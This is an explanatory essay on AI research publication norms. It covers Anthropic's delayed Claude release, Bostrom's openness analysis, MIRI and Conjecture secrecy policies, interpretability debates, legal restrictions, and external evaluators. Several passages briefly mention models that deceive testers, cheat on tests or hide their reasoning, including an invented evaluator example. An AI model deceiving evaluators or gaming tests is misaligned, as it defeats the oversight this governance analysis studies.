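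The value of publishing also depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be, and Anthropic considered three possibilities. If existing techniques are nearly sufficient, its research matters less because catastrophe is unlikely. Publication does the most good if safety is difficult but possible, because Anthropic saw its main job in that case as identifying the risks, finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading them. If the problem is practically unsolvable, Anthropic would have to persuade the world's institutions to stop developing dangerous AI. Publishing a conclusion would not be enough, because governments and rival companies would want to check the evidence before giving up something so valuable.

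When the document came out, Anthropic's staff said that no area of research was automatically safe to publish, and that they weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities. So even a lab that relies on premise 3 expects reviewers to find hard cases among its safety papers.

### Holding back a demonstration

A lab can help its rivals without publishing anything. Anthropic wanted to be careful about demonstrations "even without publication", but did not explain how a demonstration without a paper could speed others up.

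A demonstration can help rivals even when the lab withholds its method, because it changes what they think is worth trying. Suppose a company believes that a new kind of chatbot would cost $50 million to build, would earn $150 million if it worked, and has a one in five chance of working. The attempt would bring in only $30 million on average, so the company does not try. Then a competitor shows a working version without explaining how it was made. If the company now puts its chances at four in five, the attempt would bring in $120 million on average, and it starts work. A demonstration also tells researchers what to aim for and helps them get money from their managers. It helps rivals less when the result depends on an unusual trick, which they still have to find.

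Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 partly because it did not want to "kick off a race", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said the company was also unsure how safe the model was, and delayed the release by roughly six months. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile, that Amodei faced the decision that summer, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, and had to choose between likely fame and fortune and his fear of the consequences. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Amodei later called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

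With this decision, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. That is better evidence of sincerity than a refusal to publish, since secrecy about methods usually helps a company's sales. However, the accounts of the motive come from Amodei and his company. The benefit to the world is less clear, because ChatGPT set off a rush anyway. By March 2023, Vincent was describing Google and others as hurrying AI features into their products. At best, Anthropic delayed the rush from the summer to November 2022.

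Waiting for public models to catch up made some sense, since releasing a model reveals little if similar ones are already on sale. Critics say Anthropic later abandoned this restraint. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, advanced the frontier by Anthropic's own account, as have many later Claude models. The critics also say at least two early investors came away from conversations with Amodei believing Anthropic would not do this. Some employees have reportedly replied that holding back was a priority at the time but never a formal commitment. Anthropic promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrations in the 2023 document, which does not settle the dispute.

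Whatever Anthropic promised, the criticism is a problem for premise 4. A lab that withholds its papers but sells the most capable model available still shows every rival what is possible. Anthropic's best answer is that safety research needs frontier models, since some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. It added that some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles), work only on large models. These arguments support training a frontier model more strongly than selling one, although sales help pay for the training.

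### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many of them feared a few people would build AGI and decide its values. The most thorough treatment from that debate is *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and promptly publishing algorithms and scientific ideas, but he also assesses openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

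Bostrom thinks openness is probably good in the short run, because publishing an algorithm lets any number of people benefit from it at little extra cost. In the long run it might reduce research spending, because companies invest partly to profit from ideas that others lack. He finds the economic literature inconclusive on rules that force every developer to be more open. His best guess is that AI progress speeds up if one lab chooses to be more open, especially if it shares theory or better research methods. This supports premise 1, although he expects any effect on the overall speed to be modest.

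In the long run, he worries more about how close together the competitors are. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the frontier. Suppose the leader finishes a very capable system and needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. With a large lead it can take the six months, but in a close race it may lose its position to someone less careful. It has the same problem if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A larger field also makes it more likely that somebody will go ahead without safeguards. For example, if each competitor independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

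Bostrom also explains why general openness might help capabilities more than safety. He expected safety researchers to share their work anyway, so more openness would help them less, and safety could fall behind. But outsiders may be especially good at finding safety problems, because developers get clearer feedback on how well a system performs and can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

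His view of openness therefore depends on what a lab shares. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Premise 3 is that this condition holds. He thinks openness about science and code could harm safety if it continues into the final stages of development. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps governments and the public prepare but, in one simple model, also makes the race worse. He welcomes openness about goals and governance.

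Bostrom called these conclusions tentative, and they depend on values as well as facts. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want fast progress, which might cure diseases in time to help them, and may even prefer a close race because it spreads the benefits more widely. His case against late-stage openness is strongest for someone who gives future generations equal weight and wants above all to avoid a catastrophe that ends their prospects. He also accepted that secrecy makes it more likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI.

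Bostrom also argues that if dangerous AI is still far off, a method published today will probably have spread to everyone by the time it matters, so withholding it gains little. A lab could therefore publish at first and stop later, as Sutskever proposed in 2016 and OpenAI went on to do. But Bostrom points out that people who favour openness often want it as a guarantee that no company will keep the benefits of AI for itself, and a lab that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not given one.

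## The case for withholding some safety research as well

Bostrom approved of openness about safety techniques as long as it did not reveal too much else, but some AI safety researchers think it often would. They argue that people will have to understand a powerful system very well to make it safe, and that anyone who understands it that well can probably make it more powerful too. They often cite RLHF, which began as alignment research and now has obvious commercial value. If they are right, selective publication withholds too little, because a lab that publishes every safety finding will eventually reveal a capability method.

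MIRI and Conjecture, the two organisations that acted on this argument most fully, had no leading commercial model to protect, so their secrecy is harder to dismiss as a business decision.

### MIRI's default of nondisclosure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* that most of its research was now "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the default at most labs, where a reviewer needs a reason to stop a paper.

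MIRI wanted to find new foundations for AI whose workings people could understand, but Soares could not tell whether the results would be safe to share. Some insights might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Others might be like probability theory, which cannot by itself sort pictures of cats from other pictures but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares wanted to spread the first kind as widely as possible, but was much less sure that publishing the second would do good. Since he saw no reliable way to tell which kind an insight was, he favoured delays, possibly very long ones.

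Soares worried about how soon advanced AI would arrive. He thought secrecy mattered most if it was still far off, because other people would then have time to turn MIRI's ideas into capabilities. Bostrom drew nearly the opposite conclusion because he worried about who would be ahead when advanced AI arrived, which early secrecy does little to change.

Several of his other reasons would apply even if none of MIRI's ideas were dangerous. Writing up half-formed ideas took time and helped few outsiders. Researchers said they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew nothing would be shared. This evidence comes from MIRI's own staff, and it applies better to a small group doing abstract work than to a large lab whose findings other people could use right away.

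Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors, and keeping secrets would be awkward. MIRI would also do less to help researchers elsewhere, though this worried him least. Recruitment looked encouraging in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), which reported three new research staff since the previous fundraiser and forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019, but it was too early to judge the research. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the institute began shifting its focus from technical research to policy and communications in mid-2023. Because MIRI kept the technical details to itself, outsiders cannot easily judge whether secrecy sped the work up, as Soares had predicted.

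### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a start-up that works on alignment, published much more detailed rules in 2022 as its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. Conjecture applied the word only to information that could speed up the development of AGI, and expressly excluded anything merely embarrassing. Its examples include code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. They also include Conjecture's use of, or interest in, a technique that someone else had already published, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique.

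| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation | Every project member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing further |

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Any project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress was to start as secret, but staff could discuss an idea that would help alignment if the chance of a capability gain was very low. Conjecture advised staff not to brag about their work, "especially to romantic interests", and promised to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including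 its executives.

Conjecture used some arithmetic to justify dividing up its secrets among employees. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it is a good reason not to tell the whole company everything.

Readers of the policy pointed out that a secret would become harder to release as more people knew it, because every member had to agree. They also noted that outside advisers might take months to reply, and that the chief executive would know things he could not discuss in full with anyone, which would make it harder to plan strategy. Conjecture said it would review the policy every quarter. One reader asked for a public report after six months, but noted that Conjecture might struggle to write one without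 leaking information.

### The dispute over interpretability

In the spring of 2023, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether researchers should keep publishing work on mechanistic interpretability, which studies what individual parts of a network compute. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways this work could speed up progress in AI capabilities. It might directly reveal a better design, though they knew of no case where this had happened. It might give capability researchers ideas. Two capability papers had been motivated largely by Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, as their authors had confirmed. Interpretability tools might also help engineers find and fix a model's faults more quickly.

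Hobbhahn and Chan admitted that most capability advances had come from broad insights and trial and error rather than interpretability, but they did not find this very reassuring. They thought better interpretability tools would probably help safety and capabilities in proportion, so the field might have been harmless only because it was not yet very useful. More recently, Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models, though much of that study was less formal than typical interpretability research.

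Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that authors choose an audience to suit the risk. The options, from narrowest to widest, are a private draft for a few trusted people, a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, a public preprint, and a conference paper. Under their proposal, authors should show a fundamental insight about how networks work to the trusted people first, but could safely publish another example of a known kind of circuit. When unsure, authors should be cautious and ask someone more senior, because publication is irreversible.

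One argument for withholding some safety research does not involve capabilities. If researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train their models to pass those tests, and the models may still deceive people in ways nobody has thought to test. It would therefore make sense to keep some tests unpublished.

Other researchers disagreed, partly because they had different ideas of success. One, who signed as Lucius, thought alignment required enough understanding to write by hand a program that performed about as well as GPT-2, and he expected that understanding to bring huge capability gains. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large and open field. He thought it was reasonable to ask whether a result would directly help capability researchers, but he thought tracing its indirect effects was too difficult and would paralyse people. Stephen Casper pointed out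 that techniques for making networks easier to interpret often make the networks perform worse, which would be a reason to publish the techniques.

Soares took a milder position than MIRI had in 2018. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that ending open publication would slow its growth. Once researchers reached such insights, he wanted them to stop publishing and share the insights within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He thought it much more important to stop open publication of capabilities research.

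### One paper, with invented numbers

Hobbhahn and Chan believed that most of a paper's direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small community working on similar subjects. A simple calculation with entirely invented numbers shows how much depends on whether a private draft reaches those people.

Suppose 200 safety researchers could use an interpretability paper. It has a 30% chance of aiding safety, which would be worth 100 points if all 200 read it and proportionally less if fewer did. It has a 5% chance of aiding capabilities, which would do 200 points of damage if the paper became public. Publishing it is therefore worth 0.30 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 20 points. Sending it privately to *n* of the researchers is worth 30 × *n*/200 points if nobody leaks it.

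| Private readers | Published | Private, no leaks | Private, each reader has a 1% chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 8.7 |
| 160 | 20 | 24 | 16 |

If the paper doesn't leak, keeping it private is better than publishing once more than 133 people receive it. The number of private readers matters more in this comparison than the chance that the paper aids safety or the chance that it aids capabilities. With 50 private readers, publishing is still better if the chance of aiding capabilities doubles to 10%, scoring 10 points against 7.5 for privacy. With 160, privacy is still better if the chance of aiding safety rises to 45%, scoring 36 points against 35 for publishing. A paper that is likely to aid safety is therefore not always worth publishing, because private readers may provide nearly all of the benefit.

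The last column applies Conjecture's arithmetic, counting a leak as the same damage as publication. With 160 readers, the chance that at least one leaks is 80%, and publishing is better again. Adding readers increases the safety benefit but also the risk of a leak, so a private network of this size works only if its members are extremely reliable.

The size of the damage can also change whether publishing is the better choice. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a few findings would have most of the effect, good or bad, and that a run of harmless papers is weak evidence about the next major one. If the damage were 1,000 points instead of 200, publishing would be worth −20, and a private draft would be better, however few people read it, as long as nobody leaked it. The calculation is most useful for routine papers. For a fundamental insight, the result depends on the size of the damage, which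 is the quantity authors are least able to estimate.

### What secrecy costs safety researchers

The calculation treats a paper's safety benefit as fixed, but the work might improve if more people saw it. A forum user called 1a3orn argued that interpretability is partly about building tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. He would rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier, with everyone able to look inside their models easily, than have them arrive later without the tools to do so. If he is right, sharing work only within a private circle loses much more of its safety benefit than the circle's share of readers would suggest.

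Small groups also miss their own mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that authors check their work more carefully when they expect to publish it, and that publication lets others correct it. This is a serious problem for work like MIRI's. According to Soares, outsiders had to judge its value mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

Withholding safety research hurts newcomers most. Publishing is the obvious way for unknown researchers to get noticed by employers, and private drafts usually don't reach people new to the field. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* worried that outsiders would think badly of a field that published little, and that few would want to join it. Another recommended sharing work within a "local cluster", but when asked how this would work beyond a single organisation, he said he mostly meant one research group,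 for lack of a better idea.

Others doubt that such circles can keep secrets at all. The forum post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues that the number of people who know a secret is stable only at zero, one or everyone. That is too pessimistic, since physicists withheld an important result during the Second World War. But they had a common enemy, whereas AI researchers do not agree on what to keep secret. One reader of Soares's post feared that if only worried researchers held back, people who saw no danger would build the most advanced systems.

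### Restricting algorithmic secrets by law

Governments could make secrecy compulsory for everyone, including researchers who see no danger. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of "algorithmic secrets", insights that let people train powerful models with fewer resources or give models new abilities. They favour an international halt to dangerous AI development, which governments would enforce largely by monitoring chips. Better algorithms would weaken the halt by letting people do more with unmonitored chips.

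*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how the United States could classify AI research, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. It traces scientific secrecy back to physicists who acted before any government told them to. In 1940 Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding one result can therefore matter a great deal, though this one mattered partly because the Germans made a mistake that the American paper would have corrected. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that the basic science behind the bomb was already public.

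*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban some research rather than just keep it secret, including work that improves AI without using more computation. It suggests that countries could begin by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Such rules would presumably depend on what a result makes possible, so a safety team that discovered a cheaper way to train models would also have to keep it secret.

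Mark and Scher admit that classification would face a serious constitutional obstacle. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, so a ban on publishing would be a "classic prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which would be difficult for an interpretability paper with a small chance of helping someone improve a model. Under the "born secret" doctrine in nuclear law, certain information is classified from the moment anyone produces it, but the doctrine's constitutionality remains unsettled because the government dropped the case that might have let the Supreme Court decide it.

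Barnett and Scher leave the practical problems for further research, including how much secure rooms slow government projects and what anyone could do after a secret leaked. They concede that a halt would delay the benefits of AI. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that artificial bottlenecks in AI development could also concentrate the industry and let companies capture their regulators. A law against publishing the best training methods could have that effect, since companies that already had them would no longer need to worry about someone else publishing them.

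## The case for open publication

Caputo's warning about concentration is part of an older argument that labs should publish their methods in full, including the code, data and settings needed to repeat the work. Supporters expect full publication to help outsiders find more errors, students learn how modern systems are built, more organisations build them, and defenders against misuse start work sooner.

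### Errors, students and concentration

Cryptographers publish their designs so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argued that flaws in AI systems may likewise go undetected if developers do not disclose how the systems work.

Company researchers were already less open than academics before the GPT-4 report. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) sampled 565 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 94 that introduced a new model, 69 had released code. A regression suggests that purely academic teams released code about 81% of the time and purely industrial teams about 49%. The gap could be much larger or smaller, because the regression uses so few papers, none later than 2021.

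The best reply is that code helps few people check a frontier result, since hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training run. A lab can instead let researchers test the finished model under controls, which is known as structured access. Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend this, partly because it lets the developer keep its intellectual property. But testing the finished model would not show whether a new training method caused an improvement.

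Students also learn from what companies release. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65. Labs could provide much of this benefit by releasing older models or publishing after an embargo. Engineering knowledge is harder to replace. Besiroglu and colleagues found that prominent industry papers on language often dealt with splitting training across chips, saving memory and keeping training runs stable, while leading academic papers mostly did not. If companies stop publishing this work, people will have to work at one of them to learn it.

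Publishing methods should also spread power because, as Bostrom noted, it brings more developers near the frontier. In at least one formal model, a shared frontier also slows the race. The record is discouraging for universities, though. Industry labs alone produced 16 of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, and academic institutions alone produced one. Many methods were still public then, but few universities had the chips and engineers to use them. Open methods mostly help well-funded followers. This makes the industry less concentrated but brings most people no closer to building such systems.

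### When publication helps defenders

The claim that openness speeds up defensive work comes largely from computer security, where researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker and then publish it. Some AI researchers applied the same reasoning to language models. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published it with its code. The team argued that malicious people could easily build a similar model, and that defenders needed to study the threat.

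*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when this reasoning holds by comparing how much a publication helps attackers do harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it.

They first asked whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. If so, publication adds little. They then asked whether attackers could use the knowledge. A paper may contain everything an attacker needs, or it may be useless without money and expertise. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, who can study a detector to learn how to evade it.

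They asked the same two questions about defenders and added three more: whether publication will bring more people to work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers can often find flaws for themselves, so keeping them secret gives little protection. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, partly because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

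Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often resemble the locks, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Detecting machine-made speech might require monitoring private calls and tolerating false alarms. Detectors can also help attackers. When the Grover team used its detector to filter the model's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on them.

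They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, not the benefits of openness to science, economic growth and public oversight of labs. Someone could accept their conclusion and still favour publishing most papers.

### A rival lab as the reader

Shevlane and Dafoe mainly had malicious users in mind, but suggested in an appendix that their framework could also cover people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of avoiding its risks. A rival lab in a hurry fits that description. In that case the danger comes from a defect in the technology, so the defence is to fix the defect.

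| Question | Software flaw, read by a criminal | Capability method, read by a careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Would the reader have found it anyway? | Quite often | A close rival probably would; a weaker follower might not |
| Can the reader use it? | Sometimes with little skill, if attack code is public | Only with enough chips and engineers |
| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Not yet for some failures, such as a model that deceives its testers |
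| How does the fix spread? | By automatic update | The lab has to adopt it, perhaps at some cost in speed or sales |

Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to make the most difference to readers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. In an example with invented numbers, publication helps a follower more than a close rival or a university group. If *q* is the chance that a lab could use a method if it had it, and *p* is the chance that it would soon discover the method alone, publication raises the lab's chance of using the method by *q*(1 − *p*). The increase is 27 percentage points for a close rival with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.7, 54 points for a follower with *q* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.1, and 5 points for a university group with *q* = 0.05 and *p* near zero.

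Labs sometimes argue that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would reject this argument because every group could use it. They told researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A lab may still account for the chance, included in *p*, that a rival will find the method independently.

The framework also gives a good argument for openness. Suppose two labs separately discover a training method that tends to produce models that cheat on tests, and neither publishes it. Outside researchers cannot study the problem because they do not know the method exists, and each lab has to notice the cheating by itself. If either lab published the method, many people would look for the cause. A lab that withholds methods can answer that it would publish a warning about the cheating without the method. That works only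 once the lab has noticed the defect, and one of the main reasons for having outside readers is to find defects its own staff have missed.

### What open-weight developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made the best-known business case for openness in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage in its staff, who accumulate know-how and learn to innovate together. He also thought the company lost little by publishing, and that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work.

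Liang's reasoning is persuasive for a company in DeepSeek's position, because a challenger gains attention and recruits by publishing and has a smaller lead to lose. But if the advantage lies in a team's unwritten knowledge, published papers also help outsiders less than advocates of openness hope. The measured gap between open and closed models is part of the evidence on whether secrecy is as weak as he said.

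When Meta released its OPT language models in 2022, its researchers hoped that outsiders would help make them more robust and less biased or toxic, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford to release Llama because it did not make money by selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. These are sound reasons for Meta, but they do not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access.

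Some of these companies have since become more guarded. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence, around the time Meta was reportedly tightening its review of papers. Alibaba, which had released many of its Qwen models for download, kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers that year but still released smaller ones. A company that is open because openness suits its business may stop when its business changes, so a policy that relies on voluntary openness is fragile.

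### OpenAI's proofs from an unreleased model

In mathematics, it should be easy to publish a result and withhold the method used to find it, because readers can check a proof without knowing who or what produced it. A computer can check the proof if someone translates it into a formal language such as Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a proof that solutions to these equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship model.

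On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, with rules for revising and citing them. It kept the model private. According to *"Mathematicians did not ask for this"* in The Indian Express, OpenAI had been consulting mathematicians about how to release such work after criticism of the September announcement. It had first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

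AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. It says labs that continue testing them should release significant results as soon as possible. Each result should come with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. Labs that release many results at once should also say how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.

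Publishing the number of failed attempts would not reveal how OpenAI trained the model, but it would help outsiders judge what the model can do. Ten solved problems are stronger evidence of ability if the model attempted twelve than if it attempted a thousand, and checking the ten proofs won't show how many it attempted. Checking a proof also can't settle where its ideas came from. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the Navier–Stokes proof might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. To settle that question, outsiders would need to know what data the model had seen.

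OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, said the company does this work because it wants to give scientists tools that speed up discovery. It was also offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. The announcement said OpenAI tests models on open research problems during development, which explains why results exist before anyone outside can use the model. Competition also played a part. OpenAI says it used its frontier model on the Millennium problems, spending millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

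The hardest dispute concerned another Millennium problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, which is the first part of the problem, but gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), by the Columbia University blogger Peter Woit, reproduced OpenAI's explanation. The model had finished its written proof on 9 September, and the company "postponed release until the Lean formalization completed" because the work was long and complex. AGMAI had also recommended formal proofs, but wanted labs to publish without them, and say they were missing, if waiting would cause unacceptable delay.

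The formalisation was finished on 16 October, 37 days after the written proof, but the manuscript came out only on 25 November, 40 days later. For most of that time the committee was checking the material. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, on 10 November the committee said it was satisfied with the formal proof and published the code, about a million lines, but admitted that it did "not claim to fully understand" the manuscript.

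In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee's own account, Douglas, Gross and colleagues defended the wait. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, they wrote, but people have to decide whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The Navier–Stokes proof had a similar problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code is probably right, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

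These are good reasons for a short check before release, but they apply equally to the announcement. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit objected that OpenAI had publicised its claims while keeping the material secret, so nobody could challenge them for a month. OpenAI had advertised "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles, but when Woit saw the material he found no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, also by Woit, argues that the official problem excludes the kind of existence proof OpenAI produced. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem and belongs to AGMAI, called the proof a "very important milestone", so not every expert shares Woit's harsh overall verdict. Woit's complaint about the secrecy is convincing either way, because OpenAI could have stayed silent until the committee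 had finished.

Withholding the manuscript did not keep written explanations of the work scarce for long. Woit reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to reconstruct explanations from it. Douglas and colleagues eventually decided that the same group should not both set and apply a delay policy, and released everything they were holding, marked as unassessed. They still favoured a short, fixed delay in future, if physicists agreed on one in open discussion.

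Other critics object to more than the delays. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the October release "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). AGMAI's concern about a two-tier system, in which labs use tools that other mathematicians lack, is harder to dismiss. OpenAI could reply that its results are useful now, and that releasing a stronger model would also give it to people with worse intentions than mathematicians. That risk is a reason to control access to the model, perhaps by giving it to selected mathematicians, but it does not excuse hiding the failures or the prompts.

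Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved three difficult mathematics competition problems in 2024, and its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal more than a year later, according to Scientific American. Other researchers can still learn from the work after such a delay.

### Driving research underground

Strict publication norms could also backfire, because people who think a rule is wrong may continue their work in secret, leaving critics and regulators unaware of it. Secrecy in one place can also encourage secrecy elsewhere. In *Getting Access* (2026), Woit reports second-hand that some panels at a physics workshop admitted only academics, because participants feared that people connected to frontier labs would take their ideas and exploit them with better models. This is an understandable reaction to competitors with far more computing power.

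As a partial remedy, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute proposed keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky, including their subfield and the authors' institutions. Labs could do the same for papers their own reviewers block. Outsiders would then know roughly how much research was missing and in which areas, without learning the methods.

People who favour withholding can answer that frontier training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and can repeat the draft treaty's point that most researchers want to obey the law. This answer is weaker for algorithmic research, much of which needs only modest computing power, and it does not address research inside the labs, which outsiders already cannot see.

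## The case for full disclosure to auditors and regulators

Labs could show withheld material to a few qualified outsiders, such as auditors and regulators, while keeping it from the public. These outsiders could judge whether the material matters for safety, which readers could not tell from a public record of blocked papers. People who favour this also want labs to declare every cut they make in the documents they publish.

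*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to decisions such as whether to release a model. The company would write a record of each decision before acting on it, and an outside supervisor would read all of it. The public would see a summary that included who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. The company could leave things out of the summary only for a stated reason and period, and it could never hide that the record existed. The names of people who objected would stay with the supervisor, so that junior employees could object without suffering for it.

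People who disagree about publishing capability methods can still support full disclosure to auditors and regulators. Suppose a lab changes its training method and the new model hides its reasoning more often. Publishing the method might help rivals, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the change may never find the cause. If the lab shows the method to an outside evaluator who keeps it secret, the evaluator can investigate the problem without rivals learning the method.

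### Who controls the report

An external evaluator is an outside organisation that a lab allows to examine its models or internal data. They usually first agree which models, documents and staff the evaluator may see. The evaluator promises confidentiality, runs its tests and drafts a report, which the lab reads before publication. The lab may have a right to comment, which lets it point out mistakes, or a right to redact confidential details. A right of approval is much stronger, because the lab can delay the whole report until the evaluator changes it.

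In the example above, suppose the evaluator finds that the old model hid its reasoning in 2% of test runs and the new one in 9% (both figures are invented). If the lab could only redact, it would black out the description of the new method, but the report would still give both percentages. The evaluator could add that readers cannot tell from the published text whether the next model will have the same problem. If the lab had a right of approval, it could insist on removing the comparison, and readers would never learn that anyone had made it.

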